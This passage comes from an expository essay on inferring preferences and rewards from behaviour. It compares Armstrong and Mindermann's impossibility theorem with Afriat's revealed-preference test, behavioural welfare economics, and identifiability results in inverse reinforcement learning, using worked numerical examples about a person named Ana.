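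Both propositions depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair for Ana is the single symbol "0" and every other pair takes a very long string of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which each of the four operations that turn a pair into one of the degenerate pairs or into its reverse adds only a small amount to the pair's complexity. They don't say how small, but in ordinary programming languages the operations take little more than a loop and a comparison. The objection doesn't help the observer, because he would have to know the correct pair before he could design a language that favors it.

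Other simplicity requirements have similar problems. If the observer requires only a simple reward, he can still get the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere. If he requires only a simple planner, he can still get the greedy pair. If he requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, he can get a pair that is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the other half. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalizing programs that take a long time to run. This doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. It doesn't rule out the greedy and anti-greedy pairs either, if planners can read the code that computes the reward.

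Machine-learning systems usually favor simple models through *regularization*, a family of practical penalties on complicated models, rather than through Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's post about the theorem on the AI Alignment Forum, cautions that the proof does not clearly extend to all of these penalties, though he considers it suggestive.

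Someone might also object that the argument would undermine physics. Any physical theory has a twin with two extra minus signs that makes exactly the same predictions, and physicists don't worry about it. Armstrong replies in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that the twin is harmless in physics because physicists can use either theory to make predictions. But an observer who wants to act on Ana's behalf would do opposite things depending on whether he used R or −R.

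### Is the right pair more complicated?

Propositions 7 and 8 show that certain bad pairs are *about* as simple as the simplest one. This does not prove that Occam's razor picks the wrong pair, because small differences in length can matter a great deal. If the right pair were the simplest by 20 bits, Occam's razor would favor it over the indifferent pair by about a million to one.

Reversed pairs are harder to exclude because they can be as short as the originals. Often the only changes needed are replacing "highest" with "lowest" in the planner and switching the signs in the reward. The observer could exclude reversed pairs by assuming that Ana usually does better than chance at getting what she wants. This assumption is modest, but he can't infer it from her behavior, and it doesn't exclude the greedy pair, in which she always gets what she wants.

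To conclude that favoring simple pairs would mislead the observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need Conjecture 9, that a "reasonable" pair (one that fits human judgments about what is rational) is more complex than the simplest compatible pairs. They give three arguments for it, which they describe as mostly qualitative.

First, a reasonable pair must contain a lot of information about biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable pair must specify that this bias exists, how strong it is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

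This argument shows that the reasonable pair is complicated, but Ana's policy is complicated too. A full record of what she would do already includes what she would pay for chocolate after thinking of any number. A reasonable pair adds only the judgment that the number's influence is a mistake, while paying more for better chocolate isn't. If Ana's brain contains something like a reward and a biased planner, the shortest program for her policy might work by describing them. Any program for the indifferent pair would then need to contain that description plus a few more instructions, so the reasonable pair would be the simplest.

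The second argument is that judgments about rationality vary. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky reported in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a famous puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If so, an observer who knows everything about Ana's behavior still has to decide whose standards to apply. I

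## Comparing the two results assumption by assumption

Afriat's theorem and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem answer the same question for different sets of planners. Let P be the set of planners that the observer is willing to consider. The identified set is then

I(P) = {R : p(R) = π for some p in P}

It contains every reward that at least one of these planners turns into the observed behavior. Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008) uses nearly the same formula. He collects all the preferences that would produce a person's choices under some "admissible" decision process, and notes that this set may be empty.

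Afriat allows only one planner, maximization. In his setting, the formula's R ranges only over utility functions for which more is better, and because bundles can tie, a purchase fits if it is among the best bundles the shopper could afford. I(P) can then be empty. It was empty when Ana bought (1, 3) one day and (3, 1) another, so the hypothesis that she maximizes failed.

Armstrong and Mindermann admit every function from rewards to policies. I(P) then contains every reward, so no behavior could count against the model.

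Adding planners to P can only add rewards to I(P), because any reward that fit before still fits. If the observer chooses too narrow a P, it may leave out the way Ana really makes decisions, and I(P) may then leave out her real reward. A wider P reduces this risk but may make I(P) too large to be useful.

### Two planners are enough to lose the sign

The number of planners in P matters less than whether some pick the higher score and others the lower. In the earlier counting example, if P contains only the planner that picks the higher score and saves when the scores tie, three of the 16 rewards fit Ana's behavior. In all three, Ana is right to spend when her friend is in town.

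If the observer also allows for a planner that picks the lower score and saves when there is a tie, three more rewards fit, and under all three, saving is better when the friend is in town. The identified set still contains only six of the 16 rewards, but the observer no longer knows whether the weekend away was a good idea. Whatever a banking app does when the friend is in town, it will be wrong under three of the six.

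Suppose instead that P contains four planners, which all pick the action with the higher score but break ties differently. Nine rewards now fit. Both sets are larger than before, but Ana's action is at least as good as the alternative under all nine rewards, so an app that copied her would be safe.

Economists know the two-planner problem well. Bernheim calls a process that selects the worst option "masochistic" and says that anyone who refuses to rule out such processes can reverse any theory's conclusions. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine someone who knows what would make her happy but, because of a fault in her "operating system", always does what makes her least happy. Her choices are consistent, so she passes every test of rationality, and an economist would infer the exact opposite of her preferences.

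Afriat's test avoids this problem only by assuming that the shopper always prefers more. A shopper who minimized such a utility function would buy nothing, so a full basket rules minimization out. The same assumption that makes the test falsifiable therefore also fixes the sign of the utility function. Most states and actions have no equally obvious equivalent of "more".

### The two results side by side

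| | Afriat's theorem | Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A finite list of prices and purchases | The complete policy and the environment |
| Fixed assumptions | The shopper buys a best affordable bundle, more is better, and her tastes stay the same | The planner is some function from rewards to policies |
| Free to vary | The utility function | The reward and the planner |
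| Possible refutation | A loop of revealed preferences with a strict arrow | None |
| Left open | Which of the fitting utility functions is right, and so how she ranks many bundles she never bought | The entire reward, including its sign |

The comparison is not exact, because Afriat's observer sees only some purchases, while Armstrong and Mindermann's sees the whole policy. Some of the uncertainty in Afriat's theorem comes from having too few purchases, and each new one can shrink the set of utility functions that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer is uncertain entirely because he assumes nothing about the planner. Since he can't infer a reward from all of Ana's behavior, he also can't infer one from a month of it.

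The theorems also use different kinds of score. Afriat's utility function is *ordinal*, meaning that only the order of the scores matters, so squaring them, if they are all positive, would leave every purchase optimal. Rewards in a Markov decision process add up over time, so their sizes matter, and squaring them can change which plan is best. Ignoring discounting, a plan that yields rewards of 3 and 3 totals 6 and is better than one that yields 5 and 0, which totals 5. After squaring, the totals are 18 and 25, so the second plan is better.

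The most important difference is what the scores apply to. In Afriat's test, one utility function over goods has to account for every day's purchases. If Ana could have a new utility function each day, she would always pass, because for any single day's purchase, some increasing function makes it the best one. Rewards over states and actions can allow this, since each day can have its own scores if the state includes the date. The greedy pair uses this freedom fully by giving a 1 to whatever Ana does. So in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, even an observer who admits only the greedy planner can never find that I(P) is empty. Fixing the planner makes a model testable only if the reward is restricted too.

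Even the description of the options is an assumption. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of an employer who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. She may have read neither file and just prefer whichever is on top. In that case, an observer who describes her options as "A" and "B" will infer a preference between the candidates that she doesn't have.

### An impossibility result for rational people

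Economists have also proved an impossibility theorem, and theirs does not involve irrationality. Kőszegi and Rabin call it a "mathematically trivial theorem" in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) and state it formally in *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008).

Let c(X) be what a person chooses from a set of options X, and let h(x|X) be how happy she is if she picks x when the available options are X. Her happiness in situation X is then H(X) = h(c(X)|X). The theorem is that for every collection Ξ of option sets, every pattern of choices from them and every set Z in Ξ, there is a happiness function h such that

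c(X) = argmax h(x|X) over x in X, for every X in Ξ

and H(Z) > H(Y) for every other set Y in Ξ. In other words, whatever a person chooses, she could be perfectly rational and happiest in any situation we care to name.

To prove this, we can give a score of 1 to whatever she picks from each set and 0 to everything else in that set, which fits her choices. If we then add 1 to the score of every option in Z, she still makes the same choice from Z, but her happiness there is 2, while it is 1 in every other set.

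Suppose Ana always spends her $200 when she can. With both options open, her happiness might be 8 if she spends and 7 if she saves. If the bank locked the money away, her happiness might be 10, because she would no longer feel tempted, or 5, because she would resent the lock. She would make the same choices in both cases, but the lock would make her happier in only one of them.

Kőszegi and Rabin show that asking Ana whether she wants the lock does not, in general, reveal whether she would be better off with it. She might feel weak and humiliated if she had to restrain herself, and so never ask for the lock, yet be happier if the bank imposed it. Offering her the choice cannot reveal that she would prefer not to have it. More elaborate procedures, such as choices between sets of choices, fail for the same reason if she cares only about what she gets and what she could have gotten.

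Kőszegi and Rabin think this problem affects how economists should interpret real experiments. Given a choice between $11 for themselves with $25 for a stranger and $10 for each of them, most people take the $11. They may mind ending up behind a great deal, despite appearing not to, and still feel worse about costing a stranger $15. In that case, they might have been happier had the experimenter given them each $10 without offering a choice.

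Armstrong and Mindermann leave the planner free, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin fix it as maximization and let the reward depend on the available options. Kőszegi and Rabin's observer therefore knows that whatever Ana chose in a given situation was the best option for her there. An AI that picked for her from the same options could safely copy her, provided she didn't care who did the choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer doesn't know whether copying her is safe. Even under Kőszegi and Rabin's assumptions, an AI that added or removed an option would be changing her situation, and her past choices wouldn't show whether the change was good for her.

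Kőszegi and Rabin argue that choices alone can't show whether happiness with an option depends on what else was available. In many cases they are content to assume that it doesn't, and they don't conclude that economists should stop inferring welfare from choices. Such assumptions, which they call "ancillary", play the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

### Many explanations for one pattern of choices

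Bernheim makes a related argument about people whose choices fail the standard tests. By definition, no conventional utility function explains such choices, so economists have to consider unconventional explanations. But once they do, they can find many such explanations for any behavior, including behavior that passes the tests.

Bernheim's main example is present focus. For Ana, saving was worth 10 and the weekend 8, but she discounted anything not immediate by 30 percent, so she planned to save but then spent the money. Several of the interpretations he lists fit these numbers exactly.

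Perhaps the 30 percent discount is a mistake. Then saving really is better, by 10 to 8, and Ana was wrong to spend.

Or perhaps Ana truly discounts the future by 30 percent per step, but worries too much about the distant future when she plans. On the first of the month, the weekend is one step away and worth 5.6 to her, while the benefit of saving is two steps away and worth only 4.9, so her plan to save was the mistake.

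Or she may have two selves, one that values the present and the future equally and one that cares only about the present. If they bargain on the fifteenth and the far-sighted self gets 70 percent of the weight, saving scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the weekend scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 8. Whether Ana made a mistake depends on which self we side with.

No test of Ana's choices can separate these explanations, because they all predict the same choices. Some economists have proposed that a model should guide welfare judgments as long as the data do not reject it. Bernheim objects that supporters of each explanation could invoke this rule, even though they would give Ana different advice.

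### Between one planner and all planners

Many economists work between the two extremes. They relax maximization in one specific way and limit how far choices can depart from it. Without that limit, each of their models would fit any choices.

One approach is to allow a person several rankings of the options. In an old example, a diner chooses chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but chooses steak when it also has frog's legs, perhaps because a restaurant that serves frog's legs is more likely to cook steak well. No single ranking fits both choices, but two do, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain what someone would choose from every possible menu drawn from N options.

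The proof starts with some option b that the diner doesn't choose from the full menu. Each other option a gets a ranking with a at the top and b second. If she picks a from some menu, a's ranking explains it. If she picks b, the menu must be missing some other option x, and x's ranking explains it. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as N grows, almost all patterns of choice need all N − 1 rankings. An explanation with only two or three rankings is therefore informative, because most conceivable behavior would not fit it.

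However, this method is sensitive to mistakes. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, points out that someone with a single ranking who occasionally picks the wrong option may seem to need many rankings to explain their choices. In a study she discusses of 500 Danish households' milk purchases, five sets of preferences explained all the observations, but the fifth was needed for only eight of them. Liang would count another ranking only if it explains enough choices that would otherwise be errors. She proves that this recovers the right number of rankings with high probability if errors are rare and the rankings lead to sufficiently different choices. But even without errors, most sets of rankings can't be told apart by the choices they lead to.

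The rankings can also operate together, as in *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, where a person's selves combine their utility functions. Under one further assumption, explaining each "mistake" generally takes at most five functions.

Another approach is to assume that people choose the best option they notice. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, show that an apparent inconsistency can then reveal a preference. Suppose Ana is booking a hotel. When A, B and C all have rooms, she books A. When B is full, she books C, although A still has rooms. Perhaps A and B are on one website and C is on another, and she looks only at the site with more available hotels, or at C's site if there is a tie.

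An observer who assumes that Ana considers every hotel will conclude that no ranking fits her choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume only that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. Removing B changed her choice, so she must have noticed it. She booked A anyway, so she prefers A to B.

There are six ways to rank three hotels without ties. If Ana notices everything, none of the six fits her bookings. If her attention can work in any way, all six fit, because she may have noticed only the hotel she booked. The observer learns the most under Masatlioglu and colleagues' intermediate assumption, which fits only the three rankings that put A above B.

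A shopper might also consider everything but misjudge the prices. de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, measure how large these errors must be to explain her purchases. They let her misjudge the ratio of two prices by a factor of up to 1/(1 − ε), where ε is between 0 and 1. At ε = 0 she sees prices correctly, and larger values allow larger errors.

Ana bought (1, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 1) at prices (2, 1). These purchases are inconsistent because each time the bundle she didn't buy was cheaper. They can be reconciled only if, on at least one of the days, she thought the two goods cost about the same when one cost twice as much as the other. That is an error by a factor of 2, so ε is 0.5. If she could misjudge prices by any factor, then any smooth, increasing utility function with diminishing returns would fit, because some perceived prices would always make her purchases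 optimal.

de Clippel and Rozen applied their measure to the 1,182 Dutch adults whom Choi and colleagues had tested. In 15 percent of all pairs of people, it disagreed with Afriat's efficiency index about which person was more rational. Such scores therefore depend partly on the kind of error that the analyst has in mind.

Sometimes the observer makes the error. *Coarse Revealed Preference* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Afriat's theorem to cases where the analyst knows only roughly what someone bought. In one example, a shopper buys 1.5 units of one good and spends $9 on two others, priced at $2.50 and $3.50. Later she buys 3 units of the first good and spends $4.50 on the others, which now cost $3 each. An analyst who treats the other two goods as a single good with an average price of $3 will find a contradiction in her choices. But if she spent all $9 on the $2.50 good, her choices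 are consistent.

Hu and colleagues call purchases *coarsely rationalizable* if at least one way of filling in the missing details passes Afriat's test. They give an efficient procedure for checking this, which also works when the analyst is unsure of the prices. Purchases can still fail this test. For example, suppose someone bought (1, 4) when the price ratio was either 4 to 5 or 1 to 2, and (4, 1) when it was 2 to 1. She contradicted herself in either case.

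### What kind of assumption is rationality?

The choice of P also depends on what we mean by "preference". The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer treat the link between preference and choice as a convention. On their view, saying that Ana prefers the weekend just means that she would choose it, and there is no further fact for an economist to get wrong. Bernheim traces such views to Samuelson, who wanted a theory of consumers "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", and to the economist Ian Little, who wrote in 1949 that one could simply hold that it is good for people to have what they would choose.

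If rationality is a convention, the two-planner problem disappears, because "Ana minimizes her preferences" becomes a contradiction in terms. But it is then harder to explain why satisfying her preferences is good for her. Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists need more than choices even for their most basic judgments. Suppose two people each choose a or b. Both like it best when they both choose a, second best when they both choose b, and least when they choose differently. Economists say that both choosing b is worse than both choosing a. But neither person can choose between those two outcomes, so their choices never reveal this preference.

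An AI built on the convention could predict Ana's choices among options she hadn't seen before, but it would never have grounds for calling any of her choices a mistake. It would also have no basis for deciding what to do when she chooses to save on the first of the month and to spend on the fifteenth.

Kőszegi and Rabin treat rationality as a hypothesis that may be false, though they accept that choices alone can't refute it. If someone bets on heads after three tails because she thinks heads is "due", an economist can always say she just enjoys betting on heads after three tails. They reject this account because it has to be made up after the fact, whereas the hypothesis that she misunderstands chance also predicts what she will do in other situations. They also propose a way to use such mistakes to work out what people want.

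This is how most people think about each other's mistakes, but it needs an assumption from outside the data. In the betting example, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that how much someone values money doesn't depend on how a coin lands. That is hard to dispute, but we have no comparable assumption for Ana's decision to spend her savings on seeing a friend. An AI that took this approach could do better than copying her, but if its theory of her mistakes were wrong, it could also overrule her with great confidence.

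Bernheim would rather not infer hidden preferences. He thinks the usual way of identifying mistakes is circular, because economists define mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences and then infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, proposes two steps. The analyst first decides which choices deserve deference, leaving out those in which the person misunderstood what her options would lead to. The analyst then ranks option A above option B only if, in the remaining choices, she never picks B when both are available. If the lowest price someone would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how we ask, the analyst concludes only that it is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

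A banking app that followed these rules would disregard Ana's decision to spend if she made it because of a false rumor about a bonus. If her problem was self-control, she had all the facts both times, so both choices would count. The app would then have no basis for ranking the two conflicting choices, even though this is the case in which Ana might most want help. Bernheim defends this restraint because one could argue either that people see their interests more clearly from a distance or that they appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, and he finds neither position obviously superior.

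Masatlioglu and colleagues object that Bernheim's rule for ranking options can go wrong when people overlook some of them. Suppose the laptop that would suit Ana best always appears on the second page of search results, and she never looks past the first. She never buys it, so the rule ranks the laptops she does buy above it. In one of their examples, the rule and their own method rank the same two options in opposite orders. Bernheim could answer that Ana misunderstood what was for sale, so those purchases shouldn't count. But to apply that exception, the analyst would have to know what she had noticed, which would require a theory of her planner.

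## Assuming a planner and narrowing the rewards that remain

Suppose the analyst does have a theory of Ana's planner. Economists who study sequences of decisions and computer scientists who infer rewards from demonstrations mostly use *softmax choice*, in which better options are exponentially more likely to be chosen. With this planner fixed, Ana's behavior rules out most rewards. Infinitely many still fit it perfectly, though, and they differ in what they imply she would do if her circumstances changed. Economists have developed several ways to narrow the set further, each of which requires another assumption.

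### One planner from two fields

A perfect maximizer does the same thing every time she is in the same state, and real people don't. In 1987 John Rust dealt with this by assuming that the analyst sees only part of the person's situation. Each period, every action comes with a random bonus or penalty that Ana knows before she chooses and the analyst never sees. She always picks the action with the highest total, so she makes no mistakes, but to the analyst her choices look random. If the bonuses follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probability that she picks action a in state s is

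π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

where the sum runs over all her actions a′, and σ measures how large the hidden bonuses are. Q(s, a) is the value of an action, counting both its immediate reward and what it leads to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V(s′))

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

V(s) is the value of being in state s before Ana learns that period's bonuses. With σ = 1, she picks the better of two actions 73 percent of the time if their values differ by 1, and 88 percent if they differ by 2. As σ shrinks toward zero, she approaches perfect maximization.

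Computer scientists derived the same formula by a different argument. Suppose an analyst knows how much highway driving and how many sharp turns a taxi driver's routes contain on average. Many policies would match those averages. Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random one, meaning the one with the highest entropy, because this adds the fewest assumptions to the data. Their method, *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, yields the softmax formula with the same Q and V. It correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes in a test sample of taxi trips in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust show that the two models agree because the extra reward for randomness in one equals the average hidden bonus in the other.

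The randomness in the formula can be interpreted in different ways. In Rust's model, when Ana picks the option with the lower score, she has a good reason that the analyst can't see. An early Bayesian method by Ramachandran and Amir treats such choices as errors, and uses a slightly different Q because the person is assumed to plan as if she won't make any. Matějka and McKay derive softmax choice from the cost of finding out which option is better. Anyone building an app to correct Ana's mistakes would need to know which of these accounts is right. The rest of this section uses only the formula, with σ set to 1. Fixing σ doesn't by itself rule out any pattern of choices, because doubling σ and all the rewards together leaves every choice probability unchanged.

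### What the planner leaves open

In the earlier count, an analyst with 10 states and 3 actions was 10 numbers short of determining the reward. In general, the reward function has |S||A| values, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) free probabilities, so the analyst is |S| numbers short, one for each state.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly what is missing. Pick any number v(s) for each state and treat it as the value of being there. Exactly one reward then produces the observed policy under softmax choice:

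R(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v(s′))

The analyst could work out the reward if he knew how much each state was worth to Ana, but he can't learn that from her policy. Each of her choices depends on both what an action gives her now and where it leads, and the policy shows only their combined effect.

The easiest option is to set every v(s) to zero, so that the reward is the log of the choice probability. Rawat and Rust call this the "trivial estimator". If Ana takes the bus 67 percent of the time, taking the bus gets a reward of log 0.67, or −0.40. The fit is perfect because the exponential of log π is π. Like the greedy pair from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, this reward gives high scores to whatever Ana usually does.

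The trivial estimator is generally wrong because it attributes all of Ana's behavior to immediate rewards. It makes every state worth zero, so the future gives her no reason to prefer one action to another. It therefore implies that she would behave the same way however the consequences of her actions changed. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume this kind of shortsightedness. The trivial reward still compares policies correctly as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

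### Reward shaping

Suppose Ana starts each day either at home (H) or at the office (O), where she sometimes sleeps. She can stay where she is or take the bus to the other place. Her discount factor is 0.5 per day. The ride from home is worth 1 to her, and everything else is worth 0. Under softmax choice, she takes the bus 67 percent of the time from home and 57 percent of the time from the office.

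Now take any function h that gives each state a number, and change the rewards to

R_h(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected h(s′)) − h(s)

With h(H) = 0 and h(O) = 2, the rewards become:

| Action | Original reward | Calculation | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Move from home | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 | 2 |
| Stay at the office | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 | −1 |
| Move from the office | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 | −2 |

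The shaped rewards describe someone who likes the ride from home twice as much but dislikes the office. She still makes the same choices. Shaping subtracts 2 from her reward on each day that begins at the office and adds 1 to today's reward for each action that will put her there tomorrow. Since tomorrow's 2 counts as 1 today, the changes cancel.

This is *reward shaping*, which Ng and colleagues analyzed in 1999 as a way to give a learning machine hints without changing which behavior is best. Under softmax choice, every reward that fits Ana's policy is a shaped version of her true one, so shaping is the only ambiguity left for someone inferring her rewards. The trivial estimator is the shaped version in which h(s) is the true value of each state.

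Suppose the bus company now changes the route so that the bus from home loops back to Ana's door. Whichever action she picks at home, she will be there tomorrow, so only the immediate rewards matter. Under the original rewards, moving is better than staying by 1, so she should choose it 73 percent of the time. Under the shaped rewards, it is better by 2, so she should choose it 88 percent of the time. Under the trivial estimator, she should still choose it 67 percent of the time. Other choices of h can yield any probability between 0 and 100 percent, so the company cannot forecast her ridership from her past trips alone.

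The shaped reward goes wrong here because it assigns to the ride a reward that Ana gets for reaching the office. If the analyst recorded the extra 1 as a reward for arriving, it would disappear once the bus stopped going there, and both versions would give 73 percent. But in the old data every ride from home ended at the office, so he can't tell a reward for riding from a reward for arriving.

### Anchor actions

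The most common remedy is to assume that the analyst knows the reward for one action in every state. The rewards for this *anchor action* supply |S| numbers, as many as were missing. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 how to calculate the other rewards.

Under softmax choice, the log of an action's probability equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the analyst knows that staying put is worth 0 to Ana in both places. Staying leaves her in the same state tomorrow, so its value is 0.5 × V(s), and therefore

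log π(stay|s) = 0.5 × V(s) − V(s), or V(s) = −2 × log π(stay|s)

She stays 32.7 percent of the time when she is at home and 43.1 percent of the time when she is at the office, which gives V(H) = 2.24 and V(O) = 1.68. The reward for the ride from home is then log 0.673 + 2.24 − 0.5 × 1.68 = 1.00. The same calculation gives 0 for the ride back, so the analyst has recovered the original rewards.

If Ana dislikes the office and the shaped rewards are the true ones, she will make the same trips and the analyst will reach the same answer. He will conclude that the ride is worth 1 when it is worth 2, and he will forecast 73 percent for the new bus route when the correct figure is 88 percent. He cannot detect the error from the old data because, as Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002, for any discount factor and any assumed rewards for the anchor action, some set of other rewards fits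 the choices exactly.

An anchor that sounds neutral can still be a false assumption. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the analyst can fix the average reward in each state instead of the reward for a single action. Setting every average to zero would be wrong for Ana, whose rewards for the two actions average 0.5 at home and 0 at the office.

An anchor is easier to defend when the action ends the whole process. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 paper by Lee, Sudhir and Wang about people who read fiction in installments and decide after each one whether to continue. The researchers assume that quitting is worth 0 and that nothing follows it. Under softmax choice, the value of being at any point in the story is then minus the log of the probability of quitting there. If 10 percent of readers quit at some point, being there is worth 2.3. Subtracting the discounted value of the next point gives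 the appeal of a single episode, which the researchers related to the text using a neural network. They conclude that making weaker episodes free keeps readers going and can increase later purchases.

The assumption would fail if quitting felt worse at a cliffhanger than at the end of a story arc, or if readers had better things to do in the evening than at lunchtime. These differences would then appear in the estimates as differences between the episodes.

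Machine-learning researchers have also restricted the reward by assuming that it depends only on the state, not the action. Fu, Luo and Levine proved in 2018 that, under this assumption, their method recovers the reward up to a constant if each action's result is certain. They tested it on a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. A controller trained by imitation failed completely, while one trained on the inferred reward learned a new way to crawl. The assumption is false for Ana, who likes the ride itself, and her choices would show this. If only the place mattered to her, she would be equally likely to end up at home wherever she started, but she ends up there 33 percent of the time from home and 57 percent from the office.

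### Watching the same person in two environments

The analyst can also wait for the environment to change instead of assuming part of the reward. Suppose the company does reroute the bus, and Ana now takes it from home 73 percent of the time. Both actions leave her at home, so the log of the ratio of their probabilities, log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, is how much more reward she gets from riding than from staying.

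Under the old route, the same calculation gave log(0.67/0.33), or about 0.72. Since her rewards haven't changed, the 0.28 difference must come from where the bus used to take her. At a discount factor of 0.5, being at the office was therefore worth about 0.55 less to her than being at home. Putting these values into Cao and colleagues' formula shows that she gets the same reward for staying in either place and for riding home, so the shaped rewards no longer fit. Only a constant added to all four rewards is still undetermined, and it doesn't affect her choices.

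Cao and colleagues prove that this works whenever the two environments differ enough. Each environment has its own |S| unknown state values, but the reward must be the same in both, which gives |S||A| equations linking the two sets of values. When these equations have no solution, the analyst learns that no single reward fits both policies, whereas a wrong choice of anchor action never produces a contradiction that would reveal the error.

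The method fails for some changes of environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the condition for failure in terms of shaping. If shaping a reward with one function in the first environment and a different function in the second can produce the same new reward, then that new reward also fits both policies.

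A change of the right kind may also be too small to help in practice. Suppose the bus from home loops back on only one day in fifty, at random, and Ana knows this. She would then ride 67.4 percent of the time under her original rewards and 67.7 percent under the shaped ones. In theory two such environments identify the reward, but the analyst would have to watch roughly 90,000 mornings at home to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence.

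Finally, the person has to know that the environment has changed. If Ana hasn't heard about the new route, she will keep choosing the bus 67 percent of the time, and an analyst who assumes that she has heard will conclude that she doesn't care where it goes. Up to a constant, he will infer the trivial estimator. Every remedy in this section relies in this way on the person's beliefs being correct, or at least on the analyst knowing them. (When the reward is known, as in professional tennis, researchers can turn the problem around and estimate the beliefs.)

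### Watching several people

If two people want the same things, observing each in a different environment can replace observing one person in both. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn Cao and colleagues' condition into one that is easy to check. The analyst stacks the transition probabilities for both environments into one matrix, adjusted for each person's discount factor, and computes its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. The two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. Since the matrix doesn't depend on anyone's behavior, the analyst can check before running a study whether it could identify the reward.

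The environments can even be identical if the people differ in patience. A colleague with Ana's rewards but a discount factor of 0.9 would care more about where the bus goes and less about the ride, and comparing the two would identify the reward. But this works only if the analyst knows both discount factors and the two people do share the same tastes. If the colleague likes the office more, the analyst will misread a difference in taste as an effect of patience.

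Some rewards stay hidden however many people the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with a feature, such as the weather, that changes independently of everything else, including what people do. If Ana is happier on sunny days, she gets the extra happiness whatever she does, and her actions don't affect tomorrow's weather. She and everyone like her would make the same choices if they preferred rain. Her preference doesn't matter for predicting what she will do in her own city, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to offer her a job in a sunnier one.

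Rolland and colleagues also show that the reward is easier to identify if it is a weighted sum of a few chosen features, such as travel time and cost. Using fewer features leaves fewer unknowns, but makes it more likely that the list omits something people care about.

### How much people care about later

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the discount factor. In practice, economists often assume a plausible value such as 0.95, because Magnac and Thesmar's result implies that for every discount factor, some reward fits the data.

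To estimate how much people care about the future, researchers look for something that affects their future without affecting what they get now. The assumption that something works this way is called an *exclusion restriction*. For example, Finkelstein and colleagues studied data on American prescription drug insurance in which patients paid 25 percent of their drug costs until the year's total reached $2,510, and then the full cost until the total reached $5,726. A patient who has used $2,400 pays the same share for her next prescription as one who has used $1,000, but she is much closer to having to pay full price. If she cuts back before reaching the limit, she must care about later costs, and how much she cuts back is evidence of how much she cares.

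Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, keep an anchor action and also assume that some action has the same immediate reward in two states. The immediate rewards then cancel when the analyst compares choices in the two states, which leaves an equation whose only unknown is the discount factor.

Abbring and Daljord prove that the equation can have several solutions, so it doesn't always determine the discount factor, though many researchers had believed it did. In one of their examples, a person chooses an action 50 percent of the time in one state and 49 percent in another, and discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit exactly. With the lower factor, she cares less about the future, but the difference between the two futures is larger. The analyst can't check that difference separately because its size depends on the discount factor.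 The ambiguity disappears in certain problems, such as deciding when to stop or to start afresh, because one action removes the effects of earlier choices.

Unlike an anchor action, an exclusion restriction can conflict with the data, since for some data no discount factor solves the equation. But it can also be false when a solution exists. For example, patients who have already used $2,400 may be sicker than those who have used $1,000, and so benefit more from the next prescription. They would then cut back less, and the analyst would underestimate their patience.

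Describing how someone like Ana discounts the future takes two numbers. In the earlier example, she marked down everything that wasn't immediate by 30 percent. Economists write this as a present-bias factor β = 0.7, on top of an ordinary discount factor δ for each period. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that two exclusion restrictions usually leave only a finite number of possible pairs of β and δ.

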